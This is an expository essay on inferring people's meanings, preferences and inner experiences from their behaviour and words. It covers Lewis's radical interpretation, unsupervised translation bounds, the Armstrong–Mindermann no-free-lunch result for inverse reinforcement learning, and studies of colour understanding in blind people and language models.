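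Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from all of Karl's behaviour and his life history, treating his speech as just more behaviour. He would then assign meanings to Karl's sentences. If Karl's "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want to avoid saying it when there is no lion, expect a lion when he hears it, and believe that the people he talks to do the same. A learner with only text cannot follow this order.

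Lewis holds that, by definition, a set of states counts as a person's beliefs, desires and meanings only if it more or less satisfies the constraints. He also makes the factual claim that almost every human being has a set that does. Karl could therefore turn out to have no beliefs, but any beliefs he has must bear some relation to his evidence and actions. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, stresses that Lewis required only near-enough rationality, so people with ordinary lapses can still meet the definition.

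Lewis revised the view in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), where the best interpretation has to cover Karl's whole kind. He compared Karl to a defective calculator. In a certain model of calculator, a physical state counts as storing the number 6099241494 because of what that state normally does. A faulty calculator of that model stores the same number when it is in that state, even if the state has different effects in it. Likewise, Karl might believe that he is a fool even though the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include that belief. The constraints therefore define belief and meaning for people in general, but someone trying to understand one person can use them only as a prior. For the kind as a whole, the best scheme of interpretation is "ipso facto correct", and nothing further could show it to be wrong.

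If several schemes tie for best, Karl's attitudes and meanings are indeterminate wherever those schemes disagree. One option Lewis offers is to credit Karl only with what they all agree on, which is the counterpart of an identifiable quantity.

By 1974 Lewis had accepted two kinds of indeterminacy. The truth conditions of sentences do not fix the meanings of the words in them, as the example of the three guests shows. There may also be several compromises between the constraints and no solution that satisfies them all perfectly. But he refused to believe that two solutions could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still differ on what Karl believes, wants or claims. If anyone proved otherwise, he would conclude that some constraint was still missing. He called this a credo, which is fair, because he assumed that there is a fact about these things and used that assumption to judge lists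 of constraints. Someone who doubted the assumption could take the same proof as evidence for Quine's view.

Even if Lewis is right, his argument offers little help to a learner who has only text. He says he is asking how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, not how anyone could find out. If being pleased and being polite involve different physical states, Lewis's constraints could determine which soup model is right even though the text does not.

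### Some meanings are easier to have

From 1983, Lewis also held that some properties are more natural than others, in that things sharing them are more truly alike. Green things, for example, are more alike than Goodman's grue things. On the usual reading of Lewis, if a word's use fits two candidate meanings equally well, the more natural one is more *eligible* to be its meaning, so "green" means green rather than grue, and "gavagai" is about rabbits. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues that this reading misrepresents him.

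Eligibility would also rule out the shifted guests. To define the shifted "is pleased" in ordinary words, we have to say it applies to Ben if Ann is pleased, to Cleo if Ben is, and to Ann if Cleo is. But someone who had grown up with the shifted words would need an equally long definition for our "is pleased". Simplicity priors have the same problem with the choice of reference machine. Lewis answers that some properties are objectively privileged, whatever language people speak.

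If this preference is a learner's prior, it could mislead the learner about a speaker who really does have an odd concept, but if it is part of what determines meaning, that mistake is impossible, because a speaker whose words fit green and grue equally well means green. Williams (2007) considers eligibility the best reply to the permutation argument for views like Lewis's, but argues that if the world is complex enough and a language simple enough, eligibility may give words determinate but wrong meanings. Those meanings could only be wrong by some other standard, so eligibility and fit would not be all there is to meaning.

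### Translation without a dictionary

Computer programs have learned to translate between English and French, and between the programming languages Python and Java, with few or no texts paired with their translations. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask whether this could work for sperm whales. Their learner has transcripts of whale communication but cannot see what the whales are doing, so it has less evidence about the situation than Quine's linguist. It does, however, have a prior over English texts, based on how plausible each one is as a translation.

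The learner considers a limited family of translators, each of which gives different whale texts different English translations. It picks the one whose translations are most plausible overall. Goldwasser and colleagues assume the family includes a correct translator. They imagine a mermaid fluent in both languages and count a translation as an error if it differs from hers. They also assume the prior never gives her translations zero probability.

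Their example with Welsh and English shows how the method can work without a dictionary. The English sentences say that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat tiny crustaceans called mysids. If the learner knows that "bwytaodd" is the Welsh word for eating and that the eater comes next, "Bwytaodd siarc eog" has three possible translations, because three of the English sentences describe one kind of animal eating another. "Bwytaodd eog bennog" leaves two possibilities, since the three animals must form a chain. "Bwytaodd siarc siarc" leaves only one, in which "siarc" is a shark, "eog" a salmon and "bennog" a herring.

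The first of two mathematical models generalises this example. English describes links among n things, and the source language describes links among r of them. Each possible link exists with probability p, and α measures how far the two languages agree about the links, from 0 for no relation to 1 for complete agreement. After m sentences, with 99 per cent probability, the share of sentences that the learner mistranslates is at most a constant times

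log n / (α² p r) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

The second term shrinks towards zero as the learner reads more, but the first does not depend on m, so errors can remain even with unlimited text. With everything else the same, doubling r halves the first term, and halving α quadruples it. Languages that connect more things therefore need less agreement with English.

The guarantee is weak for small languages. Suppose that half of all possible links exist, the two languages agree almost completely, and both cover the same number of things. With the constants in the full theorem and unlimited text, the bound on the error falls below 100 per cent only at about 4,300 things, and below 10 per cent at about 56,000. Even so, in simulations with around ten things, translation also became more accurate as the source language grew.

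The second model assumes no grammar. It supposes that a random share α of texts is nonsense in any language, like "I died 3 times tomorrow". A wrong translator will sooner or later turn something sensible into nonsense. Suppose that one text in ten is nonsense, the family contains 2¹⁰⁰ translators (about 10³⁰), and all the wrong ones mistranslate one text in a hundred. In a language with 10,000 texts, each wrong translator makes 100 mistakes and has a chance of very roughly 1 in 30,000 of never producing nonsense, so more than 10²⁵ of them would survive. With 100,000 texts, each makes 1,000 mistakes and its chance of surviving is below 1 in 10⁴⁰, so probably none would. In general, the error is at most a constant times

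ln(number of translators) / (α × the smaller of m and the number of texts in the language)

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some families of translators no method can do much better than this. The bounds don't account for the computation needed to find the best translator, and they require a one-to-one match between the languages. Whales may discuss echolocation in ways that English cannot express, in which case even the mermaid could translate them only as "something about echolocation".

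This is a real result about underdetermination, but it does not answer Quine. Assuming the mermaid means assuming that one translation is correct, which Quine denied. The theory's prior also serves the same purpose as his practical advice. It favors "Lo, a rabbit" over "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" because English speakers are much more likely to say it, but nobody has shown that this makes it the right translation. The learner also translates into English, which the theory assumes is already understood, so the theory does not address what the English words refer to.

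A richer language cannot defeat the permutation argument either. Suppose a language says only that rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock. Three translations fit these sentences equally well, no matter how often a learner hears them. If the language adds that paper burns and the other two do not, only one translation is left, because the learner keeps the meaning of "burns" fixed while trying different meanings for the nouns. In the permutation argument, the meaning of "burns" changes along with the meaning of "paper", and so does the meaning of any other word added to the language.

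## Telling what speakers want from how well they reason

A man says he wants to quit smoking, and on his way home he buys cigarettes. At least four explanations fit.

- He wants to quit, but he is weak-willed.
- He wants to smoke, and he says what people approve of.
- He wants nothing at all, and both the remark and the purchase are fixed habits.
- He wants to be without cigarettes and to have people disapprove of him, and he always picks the option that serves his wants worst.

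Few people would take the habits or the perverse chooser seriously. The principle of charity rules out at least the perverse chooser, but we cannot use it to choose between weak will and a wish for approval, because both are common in intelligible people.

More observation does not by itself settle what a person wants, because an observer can always attribute a new fact to how the person reasons. For example, a weak-willed man who wants to quit should be glad if a friend offers to keep his money in the evenings, so turning the offer down seems to be evidence that he doesn't want to quit. But he may want to quit and be both weak-willed and too confident about tomorrow.

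### Any behaviour fits any want

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) stated this problem formally in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A *reward function* R represents what a person wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. A *policy* π is what the person does in every situation, which can include what they say. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and false beliefs. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy if p(R) = π.

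Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows a person's whole policy, so it can predict everything the person will do and would learn nothing by watching for longer. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

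Suppose the man wants either to smoke or to quit, and either buys cigarettes or does not. There are then four possible planners.

| Planner | If he wants to smoke | If he wants to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Does what serves his wants | Buys | Does not buy |
| Does the opposite | Does not buy | Buys |
| Always buys | Buys | Buys |
| Never buys | Does not buy | Does not buy |

The learner needs the probability of his behaviour given his wants, which it gets by averaging over planners:

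P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

If the learner gives each of the four planners a probability of 1/4, it expects a man to buy cigarettes with probability 1/2 whether he wants to smoke or to quit. Seeing him buy them therefore doesn't change its estimate of what he wants. The same happens with any finite number of wants and policies if the learner treats all planners as equally likely. If only the assumption about planners changes, so that the one that serves his wants gets 0.7 and each of the others gets 0.1, the probability of buying becomes 0.8 if he wants to smoke and 0.2 if he wants to quit. With the two wants equally likely beforehand, the purchase then makes it 80 per cent likely that he wants to smoke.

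A friend who wants to help him could hide his cigarettes or leave them alone. If the wrong choice would be equally bad either way and the friend has no idea which one is wrong, tossing a coin makes the expected loss half the loss from choosing wrongly, and no strategy guarantees anything better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem of this kind by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever a helper does, there is some reward function for which the loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

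### What a simplicity prior can and cannot do

A learner has to treat some planners as more plausible than others. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that giving more weight to simple pairs of planner and reward function, as the Solomonoff prior does to short programs, does not help, because some absurd pairs are very simple. They call these pairs *degenerate* and describe three.

- The person wants nothing, and the planner carries out π regardless.
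- The person wants only to do whatever π prescribes, and the planner picks the action they want most at that moment.
- The person wants only to avoid doing what π prescribes, and the planner picks the action they want least.

The simplest compatible pair is the one with the shortest program, which is K bits long. Applying that pair's planner to its reward function gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. If those instructions never take more than c bits, each degenerate pair has a program of at most K + c bits, so it is almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair.

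How much this result proves depends on c. With the Solomonoff prior's weights, if c = 10, the simplest pair can still be about 1,000 times as probable as any one of the degenerate pairs. Two such pairs count as comparably simple under the theorem, but a Bayesian would strongly favor the simpler one at those odds. The constant also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which c is small, and admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

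To show that a simplicity prior would prefer a degenerate pair to the true one, they also need the true pair to be more complex than the simplest compatible pair by more than such a constant. They conjecture that it is and argue for this informally. One argument concerns *anchoring*, the effect of irrelevant numbers on people's judgements. In an experiment they cite, the amount people were willing to pay for goods changed with the last digits of their social security numbers. A true account of these people's wants and biases would have to specify how strong the effect is for each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that separates wants from mistakes and have not found one.

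These arguments show that the true pair is complex, but people's behaviour is complex too, and every compatible pair has to reproduce it. If people really act by pursuing wants with a biased planner, the shortest program for their behaviour may contain those wants and biases. The true pair could then be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they are built from it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply in effect that the true pair also specifies which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and that this information is not in the behaviour itself. They are right, but they do not show how many extra bits it takes, so the conjecture remains open.

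Their result about opposite wants needs no conjecture. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as if it were its negative. Applying −p to −R then gives the same policy as applying p to R, because the two minus signs cancel. The two pairs describe opposite wants, but no behaviour could change the odds between them. Their programs differ in length by at most a constant, which again leaves room for an initial preference. If each minus sign adds five bits, the pair without them starts out ahead by about 1,000 to 1. But engineers often write a goal as a quantity to minimise, and in a language built around minimising, the advantage could go the other way.

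A prior that also penalises slow programs does not solve the problem, because a planner that only carries out π runs as fast as π.

Simplicity is no more reliable for choosing between the two explanations of the smoker that people would actually argue about. If he wants to quit but has a weak will, we have to specify when his will fails, such as after meals, in company and on bad days. If he wants approval, we only have to assume that he buys cigarettes when he runs out and talks about quitting when somebody is listening. The second explanation is shorter, but that is a reason to believe it only if people tend to be simple in this way.

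### What remains open when the planner is known

If the learner already knows how a person reasons, fewer explanations of that person's behaviour are possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied this easier problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed behaviour was the best possible and described every reward function that would make it so. There are many, including one under which the person wants nothing, since every policy is then equally good. To choose among them, Ng and Russell suggested looking for a reward function that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by as large a margin as possible.

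A common model allows for mistakes by assuming that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value). Like α in the Rational Speech Act model, β measures how reliably they choose the better option. Suppose the man buys cigarettes on 80 per cent of his visits to a shop, and each visit is a separate choice between buying and not buying. Then exp(β × d) = 4, where d is how much more he values buying than not buying, so β × d = 1.39.

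| Reliability (β) | Extra value of buying (d) | Kind of man |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | Prefers slightly to buy and chooses carefully |
| 1 | 1.39 | Prefers to buy and chooses fairly carefully |
| 0.1 | 13.9 | Strongly prefers to buy and chooses erratically |
| −1 | −1.39 | Prefers not to buy and tends to choose the worse option |

A learner who knows β can work out d from the product βd. Otherwise the learner knows only the product, as with the share of people who have vivid imagery. The learner can still tell the direction of the speaker's preference if β is positive, but not if β could be negative.

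In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what a learner cannot determine about the reward function of a person who makes a series of choices. Even if the learner knows β and the person's complete policy, it cannot detect two kinds of change to the reward function, because they don't affect behaviour.

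The first kind is *potential shaping*, which changes when rewards arrive:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before action a, s′ is the situation after it, and Φ assigns a number to every situation. The discount γ is how much the person values a reward one step later. Suppose γ is 0.9 per day, and Φ is 10 when the man has a craving and 0 when he does not. Compared with R₁, he gets an extra 9 on the day a craving starts, loses 1 on each day it continues, and loses 10 on the day it ends. For a craving that starts today, continues tomorrow and ends the day after, the changes add up to 9 − 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 × 10 = 0. In the long run, the total change depends only on the situation he starts in, so it cannot affect his choices. Two men could therefore make the same choices with the same probabilities even though only one gets a thrill when a craving starts. *A Lecture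 Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the same limit and how economists and computer scientists remove it with further assumptions about the reward.

The second kind of change moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action without changing their average. Suppose a shop sells a mystery pack that is equally likely to contain menthol or plain cigarettes. The man may value each at 1, or he may value menthol at 3 and plain at −1. He will buy the pack equally often in both cases, but his behaviour in the two cases will differ in a shop that sells only menthol. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function that fits behaviour perfectly in one environment can be wrong by any amount in another where the same actions lead to outcomes with different probabilities.

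Watching the man in the second shop would correct this mistake. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves for a similar type of planner that behaviour in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. But this works only if the planner is known. Otherwise, new environments do not help, because the theorem about arbitrary wants holds even when the learner knows what the man would do in every situation.

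A known flaw in someone's reasoning can make their preferences easier to infer. Skalse and colleagues show that the choices of a person who compares options without error reveal only which option is better. A Boltzmann-rational person makes more errors when two options are close, so their errors also reveal how much better one option is. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person stays away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which shows what they want.

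*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says it is well known that the standard planners are wrong in most applications. *Supervised Reward Inference*, by Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), reviews this work and reports that a wrong planner almost always leads to a wrong reward function, and that in some settings a tiny error in the planner can cause an almost unlimited error in the reward. If the smoker is weak-willed, a learner that assumes he is Boltzmann-rational will infer that he prefers to buy, and each further pack he buys will strengthen that inference.

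Economists assume a known planner when they need more than predictions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been very high. Past changes in the tax were too small to show what a large cut would do, so the researchers inferred car buyers' preferences from their choices. They then calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would leave most Danes better off. This method assumes that people buy the cars that best serve their wants, given their beliefs. If many buyers misjudge what fuel will cost them, the inferred preferences could be wrong.

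False beliefs are also part of the planner, and they are often hard to tell from unusual wants. A man who smokes "light" cigarettes may care little about his health, or he may think they are harmless. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports a similar ambiguity for confirmation bias, which appears in experiments as a tendency to learn more from positive feedback. A biased person in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased person in another where the rewards have a different scale. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how much we can infer about an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, and so how well we can predict what it would do in new circumstances.

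### Sincere testimony

Asking the man what he wants does not settle which explanation is right, because his planner also produced the answer "I want to quit", so it is part of the behaviour that every explanation already fits. If he is weak-willed, he says it because it is true. If he wants approval, he says it to get approval, and if he acts from habit, he says it out of habit. If he is a perverse chooser, who acts against his own wants, he wants disapproval and says it because it will not get him any.

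The remark becomes evidence about his wants if the learner assumes that he knows what he wants and says so honestly. Suppose he is right about himself with probability k and reports what he believes with probability h, and otherwise believes or reports the opposite. His report is then correct with probability

hk + (1 − h)(1 − k)

| Self-knowledge (k) | Honesty (h) | Chance that his report is correct |
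|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |

If the chance that a speaker is honest, or the chance that he is right about himself, is 0.5, we learn nothing from what he says. If he is honest but usually wrong about himself, the opposite of what he says is probably true. We can learn as much from a liar who is usually wrong about himself as from an honest speaker who knows himself well, because the liar's two errors usually cancel out.

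Other evidence bears more on honesty than on self-knowledge. If the man says he smoked ten cigarettes yesterday and his ashtray holds ten butts, the learner has some reason to think he is honest about his wants too, assuming that people who are honest about one tend to be honest about the other. But this kind of evidence doesn't show whether he knows what he wants. A later confession may not settle the matter either. If he says he never really wanted to quit, he may now be telling the truth, or he may find it easier to say that he didn't try than that he failed.

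One could object that people also comment on their own mistakes. When the man says "I know I shouldn't have bought these", he is calling the purchase a mistake, which a learner couldn't tell from his other behaviour. Text is full of such remarks, and a learner that believes most of them could make great progress. It would be odd to ignore them, since people rely on them all the time.

However, believing them means assuming that he is honest and knows himself, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such verdicts are unstable. Changing the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choice in a well-known puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

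### Assuming what counts as a mistake

People often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about wants and reasoning that did not come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few would be enough for a learner to infer the rest from data.

Some mistakes are hard to dispute. Hardly anyone wants to pay more for chocolate because of the digits in their social security number, so a learner can safely count that effect as a mistake. A smoker who throws his cigarettes away in the morning and buys more in the evening is a harder case. Calling the evening purchase the mistake favors what he wants in the morning over what he wants in the evening, and people who agree about the chocolate may disagree about this.

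Researchers who train AI systems on people's ratings face the same choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reviews methods that assume a lower β in situations where raters are prone to bias. It objects that these methods also discount the ratings of people who avoided the bias.

### Learning biases where the goal is known

A learner could measure how people go wrong in tasks where their goal is known, instead of assuming it. Suppose the man plays a game for money in which he has to resist pressing a tempting button, and he presses it 60 per cent of the time. The learner assumes that he would also buy cigarettes on 60 per cent of visits if he wanted to quit, and on 95 per cent if he wanted to smoke. If he then buys them on 19 of 20 visits, the odds that he wants to smoke rise by a factor of about 770. But nicotine may be much harder to resist than a button.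 If a man who wants to quit would also buy on 95 per cent of visits, the same record leaves the odds unchanged.

Early results with this approach were mixed. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found that learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a learnable approximation. Schwarzer and colleagues skip the planner and train a neural network to infer reward directly from behaviour, using examples in which the reward is known. They prove that with enough examples this method approaches the best possible inference, and on simulated robot tasks it worked even with very poor demonstrations. The proof assumes that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the examples, which would be false if people behave differently with cigarettes than with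 buttons.

Other recent studies test their methods on simulated agents. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) reliably recovered the biases of agents with 215 different combinations of settings, but it gave the learner the agents' rewards and left inferring biases and rewards together to future work. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) infers beliefs and desires by assuming that agents take nearly the shortest path to their goal. It states that its answers can be checked because the agents' true mental states are known, not because behaviour alone identifies them.

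With real people, someone has to establish the goal before the learner can measure the bias. Experimenters usually pay participants and assume that they want the money. This assumption is reasonable, but a participant who would rather finish early or please the experimenter will look biased.

### Looking at how the behaviour comes about

The theorem about arbitrary wants allows a planner to be any rule that links wants to behaviour. Real people have brains that must compute what to do, which seems to rule out the stranger explanations. A brain cannot store a separate response for every possible situation. If it works out its responses by representing goals and looking for ways to reach them, the planner of the man who supposedly wants nothing must do this too. The explanation then still includes his wants, as goals within the planner.

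The perverse chooser may also differ from an ordinary smoker only in how we describe him. If his supposed aversion to cigarettes leads him to seek them out and does everything else a desire for them normally does, it is hard to see what makes it an aversion. On David Lewis's view, a state counts as a desire partly because of how it leads people to act, so this man would want cigarettes.

When two explanations of someone's behavior describe different mechanisms, examining how the person reasons could decide between them. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only four tens would beat her. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. These opposite wants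 lead to the same action. If we could read the program she follows, we might learn whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

This works only if we know what the parts of the program represent, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. In a comment on a post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a complete model of the brain would help, and guessed that Armstrong would also want a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases off it. Researchers disagree about how objective such a rule could be, even for language models, whose internals they can inspect. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks for goal-relevant representations inside these systems without assuming a particular reward function. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither behaviour nor internal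 states provide an objective measure of goals.

The mechanism behind the smoker's behaviour could matter a great deal, because it would differ between weakness of will and a wish for approval even if he would say and do the same things in both cases. A weak-willed smoker has a desire to quit that fails to stop him buying cigarettes, whereas one who only wants approval has no such desire except when other people are listening. But his brain might also contain lasting desires both to smoke and to quit, and then a complete description of both would not settle which one to call what he wants.

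## What descriptions reveal about inner experience

The smoker's wants affect what he does, but what an experience is like might not affect anything a person says. Two people can agree that tomatoes are red and that red is closer to orange than to blue, and still wonder whether tomatoes look the same to both of them.

People often describe colours by how they relate to each other, saying for example that orange lies between red and yellow or that navy is darker than sky blue. Knowing these relations is different from knowing what the colours look like, though a person can sometimes work out a colour's appearance from them. In 1739 David Hume imagined a man who has seen every shade of blue except one, and thought the man could picture the missing shade if he saw the others laid out in order. This man can work from the neighbouring shades, but someone who has never seen any colour could learn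 the whole order without learning what any colour looks like.

### Colour without sight

John Locke described a blind man who studied colour for years and announced that he finally understood scarlet, which he said was like the sound of a trumpet. The National Eye Institute (2021) quotes the neuroscientist Marina Bedny, who traces back to Locke the common intuition that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow but would miss any deeper understanding of colour.

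Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), from Bedny's group, tested the intuition in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* by comparing 20 adults who were born blind with 19 sighted adults. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes the three experiments. In the first, participants named a common colour for each of 54 kinds of object. Only half of the blind participants said bananas are yellow, while nearly all the sighted ones did. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to share a colour, and thought this less likely for two books. They reasoned in the same way about objects from an imaginary island, such as green gems that the islanders use for power. Asked why an object like a stop sign has its colour, about half of each group mentioned convention and a quarter mentioned visibility.

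The blind participants therefore understood why things have their colours better than they knew the colours themselves. One reason may be that people seldom mention a banana's colour to someone they assume can see it. An ideal reader with a whole library would surely read somewhere that bananas are yellow, so the 50 per cent figure reflects the limits of what these people had heard, not of what language contains.

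Relations among colours are a harder test. In *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper asked people to rank all pairs of nine colours by similarity. When people with any colour vision, including colour-blind people, ranked the colours by name, their answers produced the familiar circle from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. When they saw the colours instead of the names, the circle stayed the same for people with normal vision but collapsed along the red-green dimension for the colour-blind.

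The colour-blind participants had evidently learned from other people how red differs from green, since they could not see the difference themselves. This is good evidence that language conveys relations among colours. It is also a reason for caution about recovering experience from text, because someone who read only the rankings by name could not have picked out the colour-blind participants.

The totally blind participants' rankings all fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision. Other experiments have found a rough colour circle among people born blind, so the results are mixed. Blind people do share many of sighted people's colour associations. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) reports that many people born blind associate red with heat and blue with cold. *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, by the same researchers, finds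 traces of these associations in the statistics of word use. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that people blind from an early age also think red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. In *How the Blind Hear Colour* (Saysani, 2019), people matched musical tones to colour names, and those born blind answered much like the sighted but did not distinguish red from green.

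Associations like these may not be enough to reconstruct the colour circle. A learner who knew only which colours people call hot and which they call cold could arrange them on a line from blue to red, but would need other evidence to learn that purple joins the two ends.

Knowing facts about colour is also different from using them. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to group them. In the interviews in *Non-visual colour*, people who had never seen colour knew a great deal about it and even had favourite colours, but found it more abstract than did people who had lost their colour vision. All these people had felt heat and weight and heard tones, so they had more to connect colour words with than a learner that has only text.

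### Colour in language models

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses language models to estimate how much can be learned from text about the way humans perceive the world. The paper illustrates the question with an imagined expedition to a planet whose inhabitants have vanished, leaving only a huge archive of text.

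*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) found that the relations among colour words inside models trained on text partly matched CIELAB, a standard colour space in which distance roughly reflects how different two colours look. Marjieh and colleagues later asked three of OpenAI's models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours and other stimuli. For 14 colours, the ratings from GPT-4, the newest of the three, correlated at 0.89 with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.92 for the pitch of tones but only about 0.5 for tastes and 0.4 for the sounds of instruments, even for the best model.

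GPT-4 was also trained on images, so its results don't show what a model can learn from text alone. But its advantage over the two older models was about as large for pitch and taste as for colour, which suggests that images were not the main reason for it. A bigger problem is that the colours were given as hex codes, which specify the amounts of red, green and blue light, so a model can get part of the answer from the numbers. Each prompt also included three human ratings as examples, and the human colour ratings came from a classic study that the models' training data could have described.

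A correlation can be high even if a model gets only the broad groups of colours right. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used a stricter test. They had similarity ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with normal colour vision and 257 with red-green colour-blindness, and they collected ratings of the same colours from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They then removed the labels and asked a computer to match the colours in one set of ratings to those in another, using only the differences between them. The program looks for the matching that minimises

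Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² × Γᵢₖ × Γⱼₗ

Here Dᵢⱼ is the difference between colours i and j in the first set, D′ₖₗ is the difference between colours k and l in the second, and Γᵢₖ is the weight with which the program matches i to k. If red and orange are close in the first set, the program tries to match them to two colours that are equally close in the second. The table compares people with normal colour vision to each of the alternatives.

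| Compared with | Correlation | Colours matched correctly, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| CIELAB distances | 0.71 | 4 |
| Distances between amounts of red, green and blue light | 0.60 | 5 |
| People with red-green colour-blindness | 0.57 | 7 |

Guessing would match one colour on average. Comparing the numbers in the hex codes matched only five, so GPT-4 cannot have got its result that way alone. CIELAB has nearly as high a correlation as GPT-4 but fails the stricter test almost completely.

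These models are now several generations old. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) report a more recent, less favourable result in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, although their models also date from 2023 and 2024. They compared the distances between descriptions such as "dull teal" in the models' internal activity with CIELAB distances, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In samples of 122 English descriptions, the five models trained only on text scored at most 0.20 to 0.26, usually in their earliest layers, and fell to 0.08 to 0.17 in the last layer. Descriptions containing a basic colour word scored three to four times as high as those without one. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn how people talk about colours rather than how colours look.

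The measurements don't support so strong a conclusion. People's own ratings matched CIELAB very poorly in Kawakita and colleagues' stricter test, so a low score may partly reflect CIELAB's weakness as a standard. A model's internal activity also has to represent many other things about a phrase, and these affect the distances, so information about colour can be present even when it does not dominate. Loyola and colleagues themselves trained a simple readout that classified colours as warm or cool from one model's activity with 96.7 per cent accuracy.

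Together, the studies make it likely that text contains a lot of information about how colours relate to each other. None of them tests whether a learner that knew all these relations would know what red looks like.

### Could two people's colours be swapped?

Locke also asked whether the idea that a violet produces in one man's mind could be the same as the one a marigold produces in another's. Each man would have learned to call violets "violet" and marigolds "yellow", so their words would never reveal the difference. Philosophers call this the *inverted spectrum*. Locke thought people's ideas of colours were probably much alike.

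Whether words could reveal a swap depends on the structure of colour space. Let d(x, y) be how different colours x and y look. A *symmetry* is a rearrangement s of the colours that leaves every such difference unchanged:

d(s(x), s(y)) = d(x, y) for all x and y

Suppose that s is a rearrangement of the colours, and that wherever Ann sees colour x, Ben sees s(x). If s preserves everything else that people say about colours, such as which ones look like mixtures, Ben will describe the world exactly as Ann does. The hypotheses that they see alike and that Ben's colours are rearranged are then observationally equivalent. Most rearrangements fail here because they don't preserve the relations among experiences, whereas any rearrangement works in the permutation argument about the three guests, where the meaning of every other word shifts to match.

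In *Color, Consciousness, and the Isomorphism Constraint* (1999), the psychologist Stephen Palmer examined which swaps of colour experience could go undetected. Reversing the rainbow would be detectable because it would exchange orange with blue. Orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, while pure blue does not look like a mixture, so someone with a reversed rainbow would say that the sky looks like a blend of two colours and that oranges do not. Swapping only blue and yellow would also be detectable, because the most vivid yellow is light and the most vivid blue is dark.

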